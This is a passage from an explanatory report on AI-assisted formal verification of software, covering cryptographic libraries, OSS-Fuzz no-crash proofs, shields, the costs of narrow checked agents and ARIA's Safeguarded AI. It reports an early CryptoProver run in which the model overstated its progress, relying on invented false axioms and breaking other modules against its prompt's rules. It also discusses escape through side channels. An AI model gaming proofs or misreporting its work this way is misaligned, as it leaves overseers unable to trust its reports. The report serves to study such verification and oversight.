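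*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the encryption standard ML-KEM, which does its arithmetic with remainders after division by 3,329. Division is slow, so a function called reduce avoids it. It multiplies its input x by 1,290,168, then shifts the product right by 32 bits, which divides it by 2^32 and drops the fraction, to get a quotient q. It returns x − 3,329q. Under its contract, if x is less than 6,658, the result is the remainder of x after division by 3,329.

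We prove the contract in two cases. If x is less than 3,329, the product is below 2^32, so q = 0 and the function returns x. If x is from 3,329 to 6,657, the product is at least 2^32 but below 2^33, so q = 1 and the function returns x − 3,329.

A second function adds two remainders and passes the sum to reduce. Each remainder is at most 3,328, so the sum is at most 6,656 and meets reduce's precondition. For 3,000 and 2,000, the sum is 5,000 and the result is 1,671. The proof of the second function does not depend on the constant 1,290,168. If an engineer replaces the multiplication in reduce with a comparison, only the proof about reduce has to change.

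Contracts can greatly reduce the number of paths a verifier has to check. If a program calls 30 functions one after another, and each function has two possible paths, the whole program has 2^30 paths, more than a billion. With contracts, the verifier checks each function separately, for a total of 60 paths.

They also keep individual proofs short, which matters because proof tools slow down badly on long functions. Lean's developers (2026) acknowledged in June that generating verification conditions inside a proof assistant "has not scaled so far". Such a slowdown can occur when each step of a program adds one fact to a list and the tool goes through the whole list at every step, so that n steps take n(n + 1)/2 units of work. A function of 1,000 steps would then take 500,500 units, while ten separate functions of 100 steps would take 5,050 each, or 50,500 in total.

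#### Contracts written by the generator

People have to review the contracts of the functions that outsiders call, but an untrusted generator can write the contracts of internal functions. Suppose a model weakens the postcondition of the internal function reduce to "the result is less than 2^64". The proof about reduce becomes trivial, but the proof of the function that calls it fails. If the model instead writes a postcondition that reduce doesn't satisfy, the proof about reduce fails.

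In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) applied a system called CryptoProver to curve25519-dalek, a Rust library used by the messaging app Signal. People supplied the public contracts and a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. Claude Fable 5 then wrote all the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, for $466.99. The library's developers had taken five months to verify it with a team of three. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the model started with contracts that people had already written.

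The prompt for an early version of CryptoProver prohibited inventing axioms or breaking the proofs of other modules, but no program enforced either rule. After 52 hours, the model's report listed 97.1 per cent of the verification conditions as proved. An audit found 11 proofs that relied on invented axioms, ten of which were false, and another five that broke other modules. The model never broke the one rule that a program did enforce, a ban on changing the specification being proved, in all 451 rounds. CryptoProver now enforces all these rules mechanically. The same model, starting from a fresh conversation, later proved corrected versions of the 11 properties for $45, so the earlier failures did not come from a lack of ability.

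### Properties that cut across the parts

Some properties belong to a whole system and are hard to divide into contracts for its parts. Suppose two functions each use at most 60 megabytes of memory and the computer has 100. Either function can safely run alone, but the two can't safely run at the same time.

Deadlock is similar. One program locks file 1 and then file 2, while another locks file 2 and then file 1. Each works correctly alone, but if they run together, each may lock its first file and then wait forever for the file the other holds. A common solution is a rule that every program must lock the lower-numbered file first. A verifier can then check each program against the rule separately, but somebody has to find a suitable rule, and changing it later means checking every program again.

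The seL4 team ran into this problem when they added a new kind of permission, which lets a program reply to a message once. The change affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Repairing the proofs took about one person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort.

Security is often a property of a whole system too. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals a phone's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means the conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft. Both depend on how the program creates, uses and replaces keys over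 a whole conversation.

The proofs cover libsignal's unmodified machine code for ARM processors and come to about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of what the processor's instructions do. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe them as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. AI agents can evidently prove some properties that depend on many parts of a system, though the proofs are very long.

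A property that involves somebody else's software may need tests as well as a proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that write security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. A proof can establish that their program follows its specification, but not that other programs implement the same standard the same way. The method therefore includes test connections to independent software such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH.

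### What undecidability rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Henry Rice later proved a similar result for every non-trivial property of what a program computes. Both theorems concern an algorithm that must give the right answer about *every* program, so they don't rule out verifying complicated software. A generator needs to find only one suitable program and a proof about it, and it can choose a program that is easy to prove correct.

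Suppose we ask for a program that counts how many steps a number takes to reach 1 under the Collatz rule described earlier:

```
steps := 0
while n ≠ 1:
    if n is even: n := n / 2
    else: n := 3n + 1
    steps := steps + 1
```

To prove that this program stops for every positive whole number, the generator would have to prove the Collatz conjecture. It could instead change the second line to "while n ≠ 1 and steps < 10,000". The quantity 10,000 − steps falls by one on each pass, so the loop must stop. The new program may give up before it reaches 1, so it satisfies the specification only if "unknown" is an acceptable answer.

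Undecidability imposes two limits. First, no checker can reach the right verdict on every program without help, which is one reason to ask the generator for a certificate. Second, no algorithm can calculate, from the length of a provable statement, how long its proof might have to be. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length, and logicians have shown that this is impossible.

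In practice, size is usually a greater obstacle than undecidability. If a program has a fixed amount of memory and its inputs have a maximum length, a computer could in principle settle every question about it by trying every case. But the number of possible 64-megabyte files has more than 150 million digits.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

When people want guarantees about software they already use, a generator cannot choose a program that is easy to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind *lf-lean*, published the largest attempt so far to verify such software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

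All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that receives bytes and passes them to the library. The fuzzer runs it on many inputs and watches for crashes. The researchers automatically turned these tests into specifications that cover every input, not just the ones tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check that stops the program if something the programmer assumed is false.

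OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, gives the total as about 180 million lines of Rocq. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. For cJSON, a small library for reading JSON data, 391 lines of code needed about 630,000 lines of proof.

During the attempt to prove that the libraries never crash, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Fuzzers had already run on the same entry points and missed these bugs, which is good evidence that proofs find faults that random testing doesn't.

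The guarantees cover only inputs under 64 megabytes and particular binaries for RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of Linux. According to OpenNET, the model leaves out multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at run time, and faulty hardware.

These conditions exclude most real uses of the libraries. The binaries contain a small C library called musl, but Leip quotes the researchers as saying that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, which the system loads separately. Everyone benefits when a bug is fixed in the source code, but the proofs apply only to the RISC-V binaries. Proofs for the more common binaries would be harder because a simple C program on x86 with glibc executes about ten times as many different instructions before reaching its own code as one on RISC-V with musl.

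#### Why "no crash" is a weak guarantee

A program that returns "null" for every JSON file would satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes, and so would an online shop that charges every customer twice. Both have logic bugs, meaning they break the rules for how the software should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

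A no-crash proof also covers only the functions that its entry point uses. If a library has 50 functions and the fuzz test calls three, the proof covers only those three and whatever they rely on.

The weak specification made 123 libraries manageable. "Exits normally" means the same for a JSON reader as for an image decoder, so the researchers could use one form of specification for all of them. Correct behaviour differs for every library, so somebody has to describe it separately for each one.

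The study did include two proofs of correct behaviour. One shows that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard. In the other, Claude proved that a new interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust, follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers also compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard version of Python, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and OpenNET attributes all of the differences, about 850, to known edge cases.

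### Why some proofs are so much longer

The number of lines of proof for each line of code varies enormously between projects.

| Project | Verified code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 | 27 | The code matches its full specification |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000, including specifications | 14 | The code matches published standards |
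| cJSON | 391 lines of C | 630,000 | 1,600 | The program does not crash on inputs under 64 MB |

The cJSON proof gives the weakest guarantee but is by far the longest relative to the size of the code. It covers machine code, in which one line of C may become many instructions, and the binary also contains library code. The seL4 and SymCrypt proofs cover source code.

The other reason is that people had to write and maintain the seL4 proof, so they tried to keep it short. An AI agent has little reason to remove repetition from a proof that nobody will read. A high ratio may therefore mean that a proof is longer than necessary, so the ratio is a poor measure of how difficult the program was to verify.

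### Microsoft's SymCrypt

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library for Windows. Microsoft is gradually moving it from C to Rust, and Ho and colleagues verified parts of the new code, including ML-KEM and the SHA-3 family of hash functions. They found minor flaws while doing so. They also wrote and verified experimental versions of other algorithms, which are not yet ready for production.

They translated the Rust code into Lean with Aeneas, which Ganguly and colleagues also used. AI agents then wrote the invariants, internal contracts and proofs. The proofs show that each function returns what the standard requires and never stops with an error. They don't rule out timing leaks, which Microsoft looks for with separate tests of the compiled code.

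The project began without AI, so it allows a rough comparison of verification with and without it. Ho and colleagues initially took about six months to verify one part of ML-KEM, a transformation that speeds up polynomial multiplication. By September 2026, an agent could formalize, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues do not calculate a speedup from these figures because their tools and methods had also improved.

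AI agents now also do much of the work of repairing proofs. When engineers change verified code, existing proofs often stop working even if the new code is correct. People used to repair them by hand, which was one reason companies avoided verified software. SymCrypt's Rust code is generally faster than the C code it replaces, so verification did not require a slower program.

### The cost of checking

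Even if nobody reads a proof, a checker must still process it, and AI-written proofs are long. The largest can strain even big computers, as the Fermat proof did. But according to Sutherland, nanoda checked the entire November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under half an hour.

The 180 million lines of proof for the OSS-Fuzz libraries are easier to handle than their total suggests, because they consist of separate proofs of several hundred thousand lines each. Different computers can check these proofs at the same time, and a change to one library does not affect the proofs about the others. A single 180-million-line proof of a system-wide property would be much harder to handle.

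The number of lines is only a rough guide to checking time, because a short proof can require a long calculation. For example, a one-line proof that 2,147,483,647 is prime might require the checker to try every possible divisor up to 46,340. Lean can save time by running such calculations as compiled code, outside the kernel. Some of the SymCrypt proofs do this, which adds Lean's compiler to their trusted computing base.

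Checking therefore still takes significant computation, but people can handle it by adding computers. They can't handle the work of reviewing specifications that way.

### What people still have to review

AI has greatly reduced the work of finding proofs. It has also made proofs longer, which mainly affects storage and checking. The human work of deciding what to prove has fallen much less, so it is now a larger share of the total. If a project needs 95 days to find its proofs and 5 days to review its specifications, an AI that found the proofs instantly would make the project only 20 times faster.

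The libsignal proofs show how much review time is saved by separating the proof from the specification. If a careful reviewer reads 100 lines an hour, 26,000 trusted lines take 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. At that rate, 6.5 million lines of proof would take more than 30 years.

Some of this review only has to be done once. Leip points out that people can use the same checker and processor model for many programs, so only the statements about each program are new. However, a language without a precise mathematical definition requires a lot of initial work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, an old language that is still common. People would first have to define what its programs mean, then review that definition.

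The number of program-specific statements depends more on what a program is supposed to do than on how many lines of code it has. The sorting specification in an earlier section is equally short for a 20-line program and an optimized 2,000-line one. A web browser has thousands of features, each with its own correct behaviour. People would have to describe all of those features to prove that the browser works, though they could prove that it never crashes without doing so.

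Many large programs have no complete description to start from. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) note that Python has a reference manual but no precise written definition, so in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about the copy. A second agent had to approve the work. By November the project had 613,318 lines of Lean and 4,071 approved functions, but covered only 16 per cent of CPython.

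The work led to 418 bug reports. Most describe small problems, but about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests connect those copies to the program people run.

Tolmach and Klaus make a similar point about a smaller case. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalize one of the company's software packages, and received 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but deny that such a run shows that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also optimistic about the technology, but takes little confidence from the label "formally verified" because people use it for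 very different guarantees.

When AI makes proofs easier to produce, specifications can be written in a form that is easier to review. Before AI, people had a reason to write specifications in whatever form made the proof easiest, even if it looked unlike the original standard. Ho and colleagues instead copy each standard into Lean as closely as possible, ideally line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. If the standard uses an awkward loop, the specification keeps it, and the agents do the extra proof work. This makes review easier where a good standard exists, as it does for encryption, but most software has no such standard.

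## What is given up by deploying only narrow, checked agents?

A company that uses a general AI model only to write narrow, checked agents loses some of what the model could do by working for it directly. The price has five parts:

- Some tasks have no adequate specification, so nobody can check an agent that does them.
- An agent that must be safe in the worst case may do less well in ordinary cases.
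- Checked software may run more slowly.
- People have to write and review the specifications.
- When a task changes, the specification and proof may have to change too, while a general model may need only a new instruction.

Experiments have measured the second and third parts many times. There is much less evidence about the first, which may well be the largest.

### Which tasks can people specify?

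The table sorts six tasks from the easiest to specify to the hardest.

| Task | What people can specify | What they have to judge in some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Decompressing a compressed file returns the original | How much space it saves on typical files |
| Access control | Nobody reads a file without permission | Who ought to have permission |
| Grid balancing | Limits on frequency and on the load on each line | Whether the model allows for every likely fault |
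| Clinical trial design | The chance of approving a useless drug | Whether the trial measures what matters to patients |
| Open-ended research | Whether a formal proof is valid | Which questions are worth asking |
| Conversation | Length, format and forbidden content | Whether an answer is honest, kind or useful |

Even compression is hard to specify fully. A program that returns every file unchanged meets the condition in the table but doesn't save any space. The specification can't also require every file to shrink, because there are 2^n files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so two files would have to share a compressed version. People can instead prove that a program loses no data, as Claude did for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, and measure how much space it saves on typical files. If the measurement is misleading, they waste some disk space but lose no data.

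Grid balancing requires a model of the physical world, but engineers understand the physics well. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI, the British research programme, lists grid balancing and clinical trials among the promising applications. Dalrymple looks for tasks where scientists already agree on how the system works and small measurement errors don't ruin the predictions. Ideally, the only difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts". There should also be an existing method to compare the new one with.

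A proof can cover a clinical trial's statistics without covering its choice of outcome. Suppose researchers test a useless drug, analyse the results at five evenly spaced points, and declare success if any analysis passes the usual 5 per cent test. They have about a 14 per cent chance of declaring success, so their design would fail a specification that limits the overall chance to 5 per cent. But a trial could meet that specification and still measure blood pressure when patients care about strokes.

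In research, people can often specify the result they want without being able to specify how to find it. In mathematics, a general model can search by any method and return a theorem with a proof for a checker to verify. This doesn't work for a theory of how a disease spreads, because no checker can establish that the theory is true. Ammann suggests that for scientific models of epidemics or the climate, people may have to settle for verifying that the models are consistent rather than correct.

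The loss is greatest in conversation. A checker can confirm that a reply has fewer than 200 words and contains no account numbers, but no formula defines good advice. A company that accepted only checked agents would have to give up chatbots or use them without a guarantee that their advice is good.

### The price of caution

Suppose the one-variable machine from earlier sections earns money in proportion to x and must still never go beyond x = 1. If the model allows for disturbances as large as 0.1, the controller can aim no higher than 0.9. If actual disturbances never exceed 0.02, the controller could safely aim for 0.98, so the cautious model costs about 8 per cent of the machine's potential earnings.

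Measured losses range from none to large. Zhou and colleagues' checks raised the cost of running a household battery by 2 to 9 per cent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) also measures caution by the share of actions a shield allows. In its drone simulations, one shield reduced the chance of an unsafe outcome to 0.000 and allowed 16 to 99 per cent of actions, depending on the setting and on how the drone behaved. The figures were the same whether the permitted risk was 1, 5 or 20 per cent, so this shield was stricter than it had to be.

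Restricting an agent with a shield sometimes improves its performance, because the shield also helps it learn. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent in a simple simulated world gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In a second task, the agent had to avoid an opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to do this and its reward stayed low, while the shielded agent could concentrate on reaching the goal.

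*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar advantage for agents that learn from a fixed set of past data. The shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones when data was scarce, both on average and in the worst 1 per cent of cases, but only about as well when it was plentiful.

These experiments were favourable to shields because unsafe outcomes also lost the agent points. However, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that shields can reduce rewards when risky behaviour earns points. It also shows why a penalty alone may not replace a shield. Some unshielded agents kept taking risks despite a large penalty because frequent small gains outweighed it.

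*ProSh* (2025) proves that, for any limit on expected harm, some shielded agent gets as much reward as the best agent that respects the limit. The shield therefore doesn't lower the best achievable reward any further than the limit already does, although the agent still has to learn the behaviour that achieves it.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) covers requirements with no deadline, such as "keep returning to the charger", so the shield can leave the robot's early behaviour almost unchanged. If early rewards count for more than late ones, the total loss of reward can be made arbitrarily small. The theorem assumes the robot can still meet the requirement from every state, so it doesn't apply to a robot that might fall down a staircase.

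Guarantees for neural networks can cost far more, as with the photograph classifiers that lost nearly 40 percentage points of accuracy.

### Running time

A proof adds no instructions to the finished program, so a verified program can be as fast as any other. It may be slower if it uses a simpler algorithm or omits an optimization to make the proof easier. For example, code compiled by CompCert, a verified C compiler, originally ran about 12 per cent slower than code compiled by GCC.

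A proof can also make a program faster by replacing run-time checks, as it did for Necula and Lee's packet filters. Microsoft's verified Rust code is generally faster than the C code it replaces. So for ordinary software, lost speed is a small part of what is given up, and it should shrink further as AI models get better at proving complicated algorithms correct.

### Specifications and changes

Most published figures for the cost of verification measure the cost of producing proofs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that even with an automatic solver, people often had to add annotations that most programmers had never learned to write. AI models now do much of this work, but the computing costs money. In a recent call for proposals, Ammann's programme expected each team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing in every eight-week cycle.

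Specifying a task takes more work when no published standard describes it. Before choosing what to build for the medicine supply industry, a team funded by Ammann's programme interviewed more than 80 people who worked in it.

Other benefits offset some of this effort. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model can be useful before anyone proves anything, because engineers can test their software against it. Unverified software also has drawbacks. People have to review it, and Kleppmann would rather have an AI model prove its code correct than have people read it. Anthropic argues that AI models now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough.

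Changing a verified program can be slow even when the new version is nearly the same. seL4 already had proofs for other processors when the company Proofcraft worked on a version for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design. Proofcraft announced three proofs for this version: in April 2024, that the code meets its specification; in April 2025, that programs can't alter data without permission; and in August 2026, that they can't learn secrets without permission (Proofcraft, 2026). Anyone who needed the last guarantee had to wait more than two years after the first.

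AI agents can shorten such delays, as they have for Microsoft's cryptographic library. Engineers can also avoid some proofs by treating the part that changes as an input. Suppose a hospital proves that its access-control program obeys any table of permissions it is given. An administrator can then give a new nurse access in a minute, and the proof still holds. The administrator may enter the wrong permission, but that was always possible.

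Shields can adapt in a similar way. *Follow the STARs* describes shields that can take on new requirements that something must eventually happen, without starting from scratch. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rewards fell after the first update to a shield, 1,000 episodes into training, and recovered as the agent adjusted. A general model has an advantage when nobody planned for the change, as with a new kind of task.

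### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

A company that gives up one general agent may need hundreds of narrow ones. Proofs about each agent don't automatically provide a proof about the system they form together.

Suppose the one-variable machine has a controller u = −1.5x. Alone, it gives x' = 1.2x − 1.5x + w = −0.3x + w. From anywhere in the safe range, the machine is within 0.4 of zero after one step. Engineers install a second copy as a backup, and by mistake both run at once. Now

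x' = 1.2x − 1.5x − 1.5x + w = −1.8x + w.

From x = 0.6, with no disturbance, the machine moves to −1.08, which is outside the range. Both proofs are still valid, but each assumed that no other controller was acting on the machine.

One remedy is to give each agent a contract, as programmers do with functions. Suppose the second controller comes with a proof that its action is never larger than 0.6. The first controller's proof can include that action as an extra disturbance. The machine's distance from zero after one step is then at most 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1, so it stays in the range. But whoever writes the environment model has to know about the second controller, which is difficult when the agents belong to rival companies that share a market or a power grid.

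A system can also fail because no specification covers the whole job. Suppose one agent extracts invoices from emails exactly as written, and another pays exactly the invoices it receives. If a criminal emails a false invoice, both agents meet their specifications but the company still loses money, because neither specification requires the invoice to be genuine.

Limits on the probability of an accident also weaken as the number of agents grows. If 100 agents each have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an accident in a year, these limits guarantee only that the chance of at least one such accident is no more than 10 per cent. That figure excludes accidents that the agents cause only in combination.

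Dalrymple's 2024 thesis listed "global safety from local safety" among its open questions. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered between £100,000 and £3 million per project for tools and research on systems of many agents, including ways to turn "empirical security into provable guarantees". (ARIA is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds Safeguarded AI.)

### Bounded services or general agents?

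Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can have general capability without a general agent. They could use a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, a time limit and a budget. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover whatever people wanted. No single system would have to pursue long-term goals in the world.

The generator in verified synthesis resembles Drexler's service for developing services, but Drexler doesn't require every service to have a formal specification. A chatbot could be one of his services even though nobody could prove its advice was good, so his argument supports narrow agents more strongly than it supports checked ones.

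Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition will favour agents over AI systems that only answer questions or give advice. A system that has to wait for a person's approval is slower than one that acts on its own. Agents can also become more capable by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

Narrow, checked agents can still act quickly, since a verified controller doesn't have to ask anyone before acting. But they are limited in what they can learn, because they can't look for information outside their interfaces. The generator can partly compensate by experimenting in simulations before it hands over the agent, but not when the only way to learn is to act in the real world, for example by negotiating with suppliers or running a laboratory.

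Dalrymple's 2024 thesis put rough numbers on the competition. Two players each choose between mainstream AI and safe designs, meaning systems with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple assumed that safe designs would earn 16.9 per cent of mainstream AI's value for ten years and the full value afterwards. Later income counts for less, with a discount of 5.33 per cent a year, so the value of a safe design as a fraction of mainstream AI's is

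0.169 × (1 − 1/1.0533¹⁰) + 1/1.0533¹⁰ ≈ 0.66.

On these assumptions, choosing safety means giving up about a third of the total value. Dalrymple also assumed that an accident would destroy all the value, and that the probability of an accident was 50 per cent for mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent for safe designs. The remaining assumptions concern who wins the race and what the loser keeps. The table gives a player's expected payoff.

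| Player's own choice | The other player chooses safe designs | The other player chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe designs | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Both players would prefer that they both choose safe designs. But each does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make, whether that is safe designs or mainstream AI.

None of these inputs was measured, and the conclusion depends on them. If the chance of an accident with mainstream AI were below about 34 per cent and the other assumptions stayed the same, each player would gain by choosing mainstream AI whatever the other did, which is close to what Branwen predicted. So people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether such an agreement could last.

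A compromise is to keep the general agent but let it affect the outside world only by submitting programs, each with a proof that it meets the overseers' specification. The agent can think about anything and decide which program would be useful next. This preserves more of the model's initiative than Drexler's services would, but it still excludes tasks that nobody can specify.

Supporters of this approach accept that a sufficiently capable system could probably escape through side channels that the specification leaves out, such as timing or power use. They are betting that AI models will become extremely good at writing proofs before the models become that dangerous. They treat a verified interface as one layer of defence among several.

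### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has given Safeguarded AI £59 million, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Its 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper".

1. AI models help experts to write a mathematical model of a task and a safety specification, and people audit every change.
2. A training program turns a powerful general model into an autonomous system that is easy to verify.
3. Other AI models search for a proof that, under every plausible starting condition, the chance of an unsafe outcome is below a fixed limit.
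4. A verified checker tests the proof, and people deploy the system only if it passes.

Dalrymple wanted to refute the objections that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that guaranteed systems would not be competitive, and that nobody would use them. The programme was to demonstrate, in at least one field, a system that was more effective and more robust than existing methods. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to work on applications.

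ARIA changed its plan before any gatekeeper was built. It had set aside £18 million for a single organization to develop the machine-learning parts, but cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that several new AI models in a row had exceeded expectations, and that most of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would probably arrive without a special team.

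ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications, such as power grids. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. But Ammann's programme originally hypothesised that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it now considers that hypothesis false. This is some evidence for Branwen's view of competition, since the companies did not wait for guarantees. It does not show that guaranteed systems would have performed badly, because nobody had built one to compare.

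Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs and help people review them. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient to powerful AI. The first applications are in cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow as the tools improve.

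Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software is among the easier tasks in the table. According to the call for proposals, attacks on code exploit behaviour its designers did not intend, and a proof can rule such behaviour out. The call leaves out attacks that trick people, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Ammann's programme estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of that cost.

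ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. Under the call's schedule, teams build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend another week studying the results. The first projects were due to start in September 2026.

The best practical result supporting the new plan comes from HACMS, an earlier American programme. It put formally verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles, and they withstood sustained attacks by security experts. One of the vehicles was a crewed helicopter.

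Results from the physical applications are more modest. The team that interviewed the medicine suppliers has built a library of mathematical models, identified the most promising uses, and begun to build and test systems with companies. ARIA's account includes no figures comparing a guaranteed system with current practice, the comparison proposed in the 2024 plan.
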